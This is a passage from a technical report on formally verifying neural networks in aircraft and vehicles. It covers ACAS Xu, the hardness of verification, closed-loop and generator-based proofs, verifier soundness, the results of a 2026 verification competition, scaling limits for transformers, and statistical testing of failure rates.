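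The same properties now form a standard benchmark. It has 186 tasks because Katz and colleagues later checked the first four properties on all 45 networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved every task within the 116-second limit, and PyRAT took less than four seconds for nearly all of them. PyRAT took about ten seconds to check the property that took Reluplex 50 hours. The property on which Reluplex gave no answer turned out to be false, and each of the three tools found a counterexample in under two seconds.

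### Why no method is fast in every case

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which is why no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on large networks. Their argument turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

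clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

Each clause has a value of 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the values of all n clauses. Its output reaches n only if every clause is true, so a verifier would have to solve the 3-SAT problem to prove that the output stays below n.

The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction also has to exclude values such as 0.5. One way is to require that

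ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½

which holds only when x is 0 or 1. The device printed in the Reluplex paper does not achieve this, since an input of 0.5 passes it. The conclusion is still correct. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved it, and showed that the problem is already this hard for networks with one layer. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a bound that had been missing from earlier arguments.

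NP-completeness describes the worst case, and an engineer's network may be much easier to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex always needed far fewer nested splits than the 300 neurons it could have split on. But unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, any sound and complete verifier will be slow on some networks, and engineers can't count on knowing in advance whether theirs is one of them.

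### Small changes to one picture

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust within a distance δ of an input x if changing each value in x by up to δ never changes the classification. The size of δ strongly affects how long a proof takes. At one of the ACAS Xu inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in six seconds but took four hours for δ = 0.1.

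Such a proof covers a huge number of pictures that all look alike to a person. If every pixel of the runway detector's 200 by 200 picture can change by up to two grey levels in either direction, the proof covers about 10 to the power of 28,000 pictures, all showing the same runway in the same light. If the aircraft moves a few metres closer, the edges of the runway shift to neighbouring pixels. Those pixels change by far more than two levels, so the proof does not cover the new picture.

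Researchers can define the set by physical movement instead. The competition includes a benchmark called MetaRoom, in which the camera moves and the network has to keep recognising an object in a room. Its proposers give the examples of a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. These properties mean more to an engineer than changes in pixels, but the distances are far smaller than those in a landing.

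Robustness is also weak evidence that the network learned the right thing. A detector that follows the edge of the grass could be robust around every photograph in the test set, because small changes in brightness do not move that edge. The proof is still useful because it rules out large errors caused by slight noise in the chosen pictures, including noise designed by an attacker. However, a safety argument also needs evidence about all the other pictures.

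A global version of the property would require that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. Checking it means comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and covering all inputs rather than a small region. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

### From single outputs to the moving aircraft

The ACAS Xu properties concern one instruction at a time, but avoiding a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds, what the network outputs a second later, and so on. Verifying a single output is called open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification covers the repeated cycle of measurement, output and movement.

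The difference mattered for ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the complete cycle under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They divided positions, speeds and headings into small cells and rounded each state to its cell before running the network, which left a finite number of inputs to try. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, defined as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet at the same height, to see whether an encounter could have led there from a safe distance. When the rounded system had such a path, they made the cells smaller until the path disappeared or they found a collision in the original system as well. They did find collisions in the original system, but with stricter limits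 on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

These networks were an early prototype, so the result is not evidence against a system in service. It does show that a component can still steer an aircraft into a collision even after many of its properties have been proved.

Bak and Tran's method only runs the network, without analysing its interior, so the number of neurons makes little difference. But it depends on having few possible inputs, and a camera would produce far too many. Even 128 pixels that could each be only black or white would allow more than 10³⁸ pictures.

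A simplified model of the hypothetical landing shows what other closed-loop methods do. Suppose the aircraft is e metres to one side of the runway's centreline. Once a second, the detector measures this offset with an error d of at most 1 metre, and the autopilot removes half of the measured offset:

new e = e − ½(e + d) = ½e − ½d

The new offset is therefore at most half the old one plus half a metre. Reachability analysis follows the whole set of possible positions forward in time. If the aircraft starts within 5 metres of the centreline, it will be within 3 metres after one second, within 2 after two and within 1.5 after three, and the bound then approaches 1 metre.

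The analysis must preserve the link between the aircraft's position and the correction. An offset between −5 and 5 metres leads to a correction between −3 and 3. If the verifier treated the two ranges as unrelated, its bound on the offset would grow to 8 metres after one second. Interval arithmetic gave 4 instead of 2 for the same reason, but in a closed loop the excess accumulates at every step.

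With a Lyapunov function or a safety certificate, the verifier checks only a single step from every state in a region, and the conclusion holds for a flight of any length. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that the controller always reduces until the system is close to its goal. In the example, the distance from the centreline is a Lyapunov function because it falls whenever it is greater than 1 metre. A safety certificate defines a region that contains no dangerous state and that the system cannot leave. The region within 5 metres of the centreline meets this definition because every position in it leads to one within 3 metres.

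For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network as the Lyapunov function or certificate and verify it together with the controller. The 2026 competition included both Lyapunov functions and safety certificates, and the best tools solved all of these tasks. The systems are small, though. The safety certificates are for standard control problems with two to six state variables. The Lyapunov benchmark is for a small drone whose equations of motion the proposers replaced with a shallow ReLU network, so the proof covers that approximation but does not show how closely it matches a real drone.

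The landing example has a similar gap, because it depends on the assumption that the detector is never wrong by more than 1 metre. For a camera, that assumption must hold for every picture the detector might receive during a landing, and nobody can write down that set.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

One way around the problem is to train another network to produce the pictures. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried this on an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing takes pictures, and a neural network uses them to estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A simple formula then calculates the steering angle from those estimates.

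The researchers trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. In such a network, a generator produces pictures, a discriminator tries to distinguish them from the training pictures, and each improves by competing with the other. This generator takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's position, its heading and two values that represent other variation, such as how much of a painted centreline dash is visible. Feeding the generator's output into the controller produces a combined network that maps these four numbers to a steering command and that an ordinary verifier can handle.

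The researchers then used reachability analysis, dividing the possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could output for any picture from the generator, and they used the equations of motion to find the cells that the aircraft could reach next. If no chain of cells from a starting point led off the runway, the aircraft was safe from that point. The researchers proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move close to the centre within a few seconds.

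However, the guarantee covers only pictures the generator can produce. All the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. To measure how well the generator covers them, Katz, Corso and colleagues calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest one the generator can produce. This check cannot detect real-world conditions missing from the training pictures. If every training picture had grass beside the runway, the generator would produce grass too, and a controller that steered by the grass could still pass verification.

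The proof also required simpler pictures and a simpler generator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that the researchers reduced colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut each picture from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it, because the verification tools could not handle the original. A competition benchmark based on the same combined network narrows the guarantee further. The two extra values ranged from −1 to 1 during training, but the benchmark restricts both to between −0.8 and 0.8, so it covers 64% of the possible combinations.

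A generator can also produce images that no camera would take. The verifier may then find a failure that could never happen, and engineers have to work out whether to take it seriously. Harder tasks are still unsolved, such as emergency braking, in which a car uses a camera to estimate its distance from an obstacle and adjusts the brakes 20 times a second. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes this task as a benchmark that "remains open".

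With this approach, an assessor has to ask whether the generator can produce all the pictures that matter, rather than whether the detector works on all real pictures. Answering that question requires the same evidence about coverage and representativeness as any other use of data, and the answer will be a statistical estimate even though the rest of the argument is a proof.

### Trusting the verifier

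A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it makes errors, and rounding is one source of them. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders.

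Rounding can therefore make the verifier's own calculations slightly wrong. It can also mean that a correct proof about the mathematical network does not hold for the network as it runs on the aircraft's computer. To limit errors in its own calculations, Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

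The leading neural network verifiers leave out details of the network's program code, such as rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes verifying the code itself, including the rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can represent these details, but they cannot yet handle networks of realistic size, and half of those tested gave a significant number of wrong answers. In the meantime, engineers can prove a stricter limit than they need, such as 4.9 pixels instead of 5, but they still need a bound on the rounding error to know that the margin is large enough.

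Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, so developers have a strong reason to be careful. Even so, eight of the 13 tools had incorrect results in the main part of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
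| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Many of these were not false proofs. Agate's developer traced its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that garbled the tool's counterexamples. A bad counterexample is fairly harmless, since anyone can check it by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to detect, and the organisers normally discover one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property.

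In a benchmark of 200 robustness tasks for vision transformers, a type of image network, the verifier ACT reported proving every property. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the tasks for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's full marks cannot show whether its other 77 proofs are valid.

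Benchmarks with known answers help reveal errors in verifiers. One contains 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. These networks are much like those in the proof of NP-completeness. Another, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples designed to be hard to find with the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result and eight of NeuralSAT's occurred on SoundnessBench.

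Rounding also complicates the scoring of verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that narrowly failed to meet the requirements, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the details of the software that runs the network.

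A proof certificate would remove the need to trust the verifier. The verifier would output a proof detailed enough for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the small network with two inputs, the certificate would list the three final cases and the linear bound used in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover all possible inputs and that the bounds are correct, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. It would not need the verifier's method for choosing the cases, which accounts for most of the complexity.

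Katz and colleagues suggested such certificates in 2017. Several research groups have since developed them, but Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring them from every tool as a longer-term goal. Certificates are more useful now that AI tools can help write verifiers. A team built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it had no incorrect results in the main competition. Aviation normally judges software by its development process. An assessor would find that hard to do for a verifier written this way, but could still check its certificates. A certificate would cover only the mathematical claim, so the assessor would need separate evidence that the input set contains the pictures that matter and that the deployed code computes the same function.

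## Why verification falls behind model size, and what can be done

Some of the reasons verifiers fall behind as models grow are mathematical, and better tools will not remove them. Engineering can reduce the others, which come from how current tools work.

### Neurons that could go either way

A verifier has to split only the undecided neurons, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the input set. Splitting 20 of them creates up to about a million cases, and splitting 40 creates up to about a trillion. Larger networks usually have more undecided neurons, and a larger input set produces more of them in the same network.

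Size is therefore only an indirect cause. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided neurons. In the 2026 verification competition, the two best tools solved all 120 tasks in a benchmark of original and rewritten networks. PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94.

NP-completeness is a limit of principle, but it concerns the worst case. Developers can still try to build networks with few undecided neurons.

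### Bounds that loosen from layer to layer

Suppose a layer replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, and a network repeats this layer many times. Two such layers double both numbers. Interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as independent, so it doubles the width of the range at every layer. Its range is twice as wide as the true range after two layers and 1,024 times as wide after 20.

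Linear relaxation avoids this error by tracking the connection, but it adds its own error at every undecided ReLU. If the input to a ReLU lies between −r and r, the straight line above its graph is r/2 too high at zero. A wider range therefore causes a larger error, which widens the ranges in the next layer and leaves more neurons there undecided.

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give an idea of how quickly a verifier's bounds can loosen. They divided the verifier's calculations between two graphics processors, which almost halved the peak memory on each. For some hidden layers, however, they had to replace linear relaxation with interval arithmetic. The bounds were still correct, but they were up to 5.6 units looser for a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons and up to 792 units looser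 for one with six layers.

Memory also limits current tools. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN tunes a slope for every undecided neuron in every subproblem and handles thousands of subproblems at once. One of the digit classifiers has only 1.5 megabytes of weights, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that verifying it used about 1.5 gigabytes of memory with 4,096 subproblems at a time and about 0.2 gigabytes with 512. Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory in this case, because the slopes took up nearly all of it. They suggest dividing the slopes as well but have not yet tried it.

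More splitting can remove the relaxation error in a ReLU network, but it creates more cases to check. Better bounds and more memory therefore delay the exponential growth in the number of cases but do not eliminate it.

### Why attention is harder to bound

Many foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, are transformers. A transformer splits a picture into patches, or a text into words and parts of words. In a step called attention, it calculates how much each piece should affect the processing of every other. Each piece has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The score for a pair of pieces is the sum of the products of matching entries in one piece's query and the other's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

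In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies inputs by fixed weights. In attention it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a flat plane fits their product badly. Take a query entry q and a key entry k, each between −1 and 1. Two planes lie above the product everywhere in this range:

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ −q + k + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane is exact there, but the first gives 3, which is 4 too high. At the opposite corner, the first plane is exact and the second is 4 too high. The largest error of either plane equals the width of q's range times the width of k's range, so doubling both widths quadruples the error, whereas doubling the width of a ReLU's input range only doubles its error.

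A verifier could use whichever plane is lower at each point, but the combined bound would no longer be linear, and the number of planes would grow exponentially through the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses the lower of the two planes with a ReLU. The standard linear bounds for ReLUs then give a weighted average of the planes, and the verifier can tune the weights. In the example, weighting the planes equally gives the constant bound 1, which is never more than 2 too high.

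Softmax adds another difficulty, since every weight depends on all the scores. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.88 at once, although they must add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 1,400 tasks in which one word of a film or business review changes slightly. On six-layer models, it could sometimes prove robustness against changes 3.6 times as large as those an earlier method could handle. The models had at most six layers and used a simplified form of normalisation, a step that keeps numbers within a similar range. The mathematics of attention does not rule out better bounds, so much of this difficulty comes from the limits of present tools.

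### Camera pictures and tasks without a specification

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five input ranges gives 32 pieces, each with tighter bounds. Halving the range of every pixel in the hypothetical runway detector's 200 by 200 picture would give about 10 to the power of 12,000 pieces. For pictures this size, the verifier has to split neurons, or someone has to describe the pictures with a few numbers, as the generator in the taxiing study does.

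Large models also tend to take on vaguer tasks than avoiding a collision, such as following an instruction to "pull over somewhere safe", and it is hard to write down what the model should do in these cases. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules, whereas a network works with pixels and learned features. Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a property to prove, and for foundation models the difficulty of specifying that property is probably a more serious limit than the verifier's speed.

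### What the 2026 competition measured

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%) in the main part and all 245 in a smaller part for less popular benchmarks. One table in the competition's report lists seven benchmarks, including those with the largest network and the vision transformers, in the smaller part, but the detailed results list them in the main part. The winner's results add up to 3,164 only if those seven are counted in the main part.

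These are some of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
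| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |

The solve rate is only weakly related to the number of parameters. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but only two inputs and a structure in which many weights are zero. The network in the Lyapunov benchmark for a small drone has only 275 parameters, yet PyRAT proved none of its 68 true properties.

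A third of the tasks concern the sentence classifiers. In this benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network classifies the list. The proofs cover only the tiny network, not the far larger language model. Without these tasks, the winner's solve rate would be 91%.

Of the 209 tasks that the winner did not solve, 205 were in seven benchmarks of image-recognition networks, including 77 on vision transformers. The proposers had cut these transformers to two or three layers and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind to make them verifiable at all. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the tasks allow each pixel to change by just one grey level.

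No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. All 36 of the winner's results were counterexamples, meaning small changes to a picture that made the network misread the sign. An engineer needs proofs to approve a component, but the competition awards the same points for a counterexample, which is often much easier to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

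The overall rate also depends on how people choose the tasks. A benchmark enters the main part of the competition if at least half of the participants vote for it. Some proposers lowered the rate by removing tasks that a simple method could already solve, and others raised it by replacing parts of a network with smaller ones. For example, the proposers of the YOLO benchmark kept the output format of a well-known object detector but replaced its main part with a much smaller network. To measure scaling, someone would have to train the same kind of network at several sizes on the same task and verify the same properties at each size.

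The competition results may also understate what is possible. Each tool ran on a single rented computer with at most 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and usually had a few minutes or less per task. A manufacturer could spend weeks of computing time on one important proof. But in the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, so a thousand times as much time allows for only about ten more of them.

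### How far deployed models have moved ahead

The VGG16 benchmark dates from the 2022 competition, and its network was still the largest in 2026. But the main part of the competition grew from the 16 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025 to 24 in 2026.

Models for robots and cars grew much faster. Google's RT-1, which controlled a robot arm in 2022, had 35 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. Its 2023 successor, RT-2, had up to 55 billion. OpenVLA, a robot model that university researchers and their partners released in 2024, has 7 billion, 200 times as many as RT-1. Nvidia's PilotNet steered a car in 2016 with about 250,000 parameters. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, a driving model released in January 2026, has 10 billion.

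| Compared with Alpamayo 1 (10 billion parameters) | Parameters | Alpamayo 1 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network in the 2026 competition (VGG16) | 138 million | about 70 |
| Larger of the two networks in the vision-transformer benchmark | 76,000 | about 130,000 |

The vision transformers are the better comparison, because Alpamayo and the recent robot models are also built on transformers. VGG16's parameter count is misleading because its last three layers hold about 90% of the parameters. Alpamayo and the robot models are research models, and companies seldom publish the size of the networks in the vehicles they sell. Nvidia offers Alpamayo mainly as a teacher for smaller models that would run in the car, so the gap between deployed driving models and verified networks may be narrower. Even so, a deployed model with 100 million parameters would be more than 1,000 times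 as large as the benchmark's transformers.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can make verification easier by including it in the training. In certified training, the loss depends partly on the worst output that interval arithmetic allows for a slightly changed picture. Gradient descent then favours parameters that keep the ranges narrow and leave few neurons undecided. The most accurate methods mix this worst case with the loss on deliberately difficult examples:

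loss = (1 − α) · loss on an attacked picture + α · loss on the worst case from interval bounds

A higher α makes the network easier to verify and usually less accurate.

One of the competition's new benchmarks comes from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained in this way. Before choosing the tasks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

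| Pictures and permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
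| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10 with a change of two grey levels, the wide network was slightly more accurate than the normal one, but its certified accuracy was almost six percentage points lower and more than twice as many of its checks timed out. These results don't show which network is more robust, because if every timed-out property were true, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, reversing their order.

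Networks trained for the larger change had far fewer timeouts, but they misclassified more than 40% of the pictures. Ordinary training exceeds 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the best of these networks makes at least three times as many mistakes. The hypothetical runway detector is allowed only one error in 10,000 landings, and a proof that it resists tiny changes would not make up for such a loss of accuracy. Certified training is more promising for controllers with only a few inputs, where training can cover the whole range of states and the restriction reduces accuracy less.

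### Guarantees from running the network many times

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior, so it works on a model of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If at least a proportion p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, with p above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

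R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts the proportion into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Suppose the hypothetical detector only had to decide whether a runway is in view. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99%. Then R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over 40,000 pixels, each pixel can change by 0.0029, less than one grey level. With four times as many pixels, the permitted change per pixel would halve.

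The proportion p is also an estimate. To be 99.9% confident that it is at least 99%, the system needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer. At ten pictures a second, the aircraft's computer would have to run the network almost 7,000 times a second. The network also has to recognise runways through heavy noise, which usually reduces its accuracy. The guarantee covers only the vote, so it does not hold if an engineer certifies the vote and then installs the plain network. Versions for numerical outputs use the median instead of a vote, but they too cover only small changes to one picture.

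Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, one that doesn't depend on the size of the network. Developers measure the network's error on a set of examples and sort the results. If they use 999 independent landings and the next landing comes from the same distribution, its error will be no larger than the 990th smallest measured error with a probability of at least 99%. A guarantee of 99.99% would need at least 9,999 landings, and any distribution shift can invalidate the guarantee. Two competition tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, include conformal methods for networks that are too large for their exact analysis.

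Sampling without a statistical guarantee takes even less computation. SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, tries many inputs, searches around those that give the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound. One benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters that generate pictures of a vehicle at a given distance and then estimate that distance. SobolBox answered all 21 of the benchmark's tasks, more than any other tool, but got two wrong. It is useful to a developer looking for faults, but an assessor could not accept a property as proved because SobolBox found no violation.

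### Smaller networks and proofs about parts

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Developers can then verify the small network and install it in place of the large one. The ACAS Xu networks were made in a similar way, by training them to imitate a much larger table of computed answers. The guarantee is as strong as any other proof about a small network, but the installed system loses whatever the small network fails to learn.

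If the large model stays in service, a proof about the small one does not apply to it. Suppose the small runway detector is always within three pixels of the true corner. To conclude from this that the large detector is always within five, one would have to prove that the two never differ by more than two pixels, which requires analysing both networks. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several networks, but it does not make the large network's outputs easier to bound. Agreement on a million test pictures would be statistical evidence, with the same gaps in coverage as any other test.

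Engineers can also leave the large model whole and prove properties of the parts around it. Each part has a contract, which lists what the part may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. In the simplified landing, the detector must measure the aircraft's sideways position to within 1 metre. The autopilot may assume this accuracy, and must guarantee that an aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline stays within 5 metres. The proof that the autopilot meets its contract takes a few lines, however large the detector is.

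The detector's contract remains unproved. If tests support it for all but one landing in 10,000, the conclusion about the aircraft's path can't be more reliable than that. Zheng and colleagues accept this limit and allow contracts that are probabilistic or depend on the conditions. They recommend that a contract also specify the coordinate system, the units, how long an output remains valid and how the component reports uncertainty. A detector that can answer "unknown" gives the rest of the system a chance to react, whereas a wrong position reported with high confidence goes straight to the autopilot.

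Contracts require an interface where the large model outputs something an engineer can define, such as a position or a list of objects with their speeds. A model that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such interface, and adding one may reduce the performance that led developers to choose the model.

### Proofs based on what the network has learned

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a network do what. Researchers usually establish such findings on individual inputs, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding holds throughout a neighbourhood of inputs. To determine which word a part of the network attends to most, the verifier can compare the scores directly without bounding softmax, because softmax preserves their order.

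The choice of neighbourhood matters here. The paper compared two attention heads, units that each carry out their own attention calculation, in the small language model BERT-tiny, using three sets of five paraphrases. The bounds distinguished the two heads when the neighbourhood was shaped by the paraphrases, but not when it was the usual one, in which every number may change by a small amount.

The method is meant to scale to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is still far smaller than a current robot model. Its certificates cover only an internal mechanism, so someone would still have to show that the mechanism makes the output safe. For the hypothetical detector, a proof that one part always attends to the runway and never to the grass would address a fault that local robustness misses, but someone would first have to define "runway" and "grass" for the proof, which is the specification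 problem again. At present, these methods are more useful for understanding a failure than for approving a component.

### Verifiers written by AI

Some obstacles are just programming. A verifier needs separate code for every kind of layer, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to fix three incompatibilities before a vision transformer would run in their version of α,β-CROWN. AI coding tools can speed up this work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck solved 3,108 tasks in the main part of the competition, only 56 fewer than the winner, and did slightly better than the winner on one set of image classifiers.

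Wehbe, Bak and another colleague also entered nnenum, an older tool that won the 2020 competition, and it solved 1,378 tasks. Vibecheck had an advantage because nnenum ran without a graphics processor, but Vibecheck was built in two months with AI assistance and still clearly outperformed a tool that had been developed for years.

Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, including linear bounds, tuned slopes and branch-and-bound, although its developers think part of the search may be new. It also did poorly where the other tools did. It proved 111 of the 200 vision-transformer properties, against the winner's 123, and solved 33 of the 60 tasks from Kaulen's certifiably trained networks, against 38. So far, AI has made it much easier to build a verifier close to the best one, but it hasn't changed which networks are too hard to verify. AI could still produce better algorithms, which would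 help most with loose bounds, attention and memory.

### Whether anyone needs to verify a whole foundation model

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should not make a foundation model the trusted core of a vehicle or robot. Even a high score or a proof for the model alone would not establish that the complete system is safe, because information can be lost or distorted between perception, planning and control. Under their approach, the model would propose interpretations and plans, and engineers would have its outputs checked independently wherever someone can specify what is correct and keep a verified controller ready to take over. They would then focus proofs on the interfaces and smaller parts, where current tools already work.

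Other researchers continue to work on the models themselves. Liu and colleagues see an urgent need to ensure that transformers are robust, since developers are putting them into safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving. There is a good argument for this work even if not everything a model can do can be verified, because checks around a model catch only errors that something outside the model can recognise. If a car's model overlooks a pedestrian, the list of objects it passes to the planner may still be consistent, and the car will drive on even if the planner has been proved correct. Zheng and colleagues themselves acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into any scene description based on that perception.

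Whether the model itself needs verifying depends on what it does. If it suggests a route and a conventional program can check every suggestion against a map and the traffic rules, verifying the model would add little. If the model is the only component that can detect pedestrians, the safety argument needs evidence about the model itself. No verifier can provide that evidence today, because neither the set of possible pictures nor the property to be verified has an exact definition. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, would reduce the dependence on the model, but the safety argument would have to use measured failure rates to justify any dependence that remains.

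## Measuring failure rates by testing

The proof that the hypothetical aircraft stays near the centreline holds only while the detector's error is at most 1 metre. Nobody can prove that limit for real camera pictures, so testing has to establish how often the detector exceeds it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity to measure as the sum of the probabilities that each input the network gets wrong will occur in use. This is the probability of failure on demand, a measure from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

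Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think a learned model in a real application is unlikely to be fault-free, because its failures are too easy to find. Its failure rate is therefore above zero and has to be measured.

### The zero-failure rule

If the detector is wrong in a proportion p of landings, and landings are independent of one another, the chance of n correct landings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test is convincing if a detector that misses the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

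(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The detector's share of the safety requirement is one error in 10,000 landings, so it has to complete about 30,000 landings without an error. Without a monitor, the detector would have to meet the whole target of one in 10 million, which takes 30 million landings. Ten aircraft that each fly 20 approaches a day would finish the first test in 150 days and the second in about 410 years.

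Engineers describe the result as 95% confidence, which means that a detector with a failure rate above p would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below p.

One error during the test raises the number of landings. The chance of at most one error has to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

If the test allows one error, np must be about 4.74, which means 47,400 landings for a rate of one in 10,000. Allowing two errors raises the number to about 63,000. Engineers have to choose how many errors to allow before they start. If they plan for 30,000 landings with no errors, see one error and then extend the test to 47,400, a detector exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

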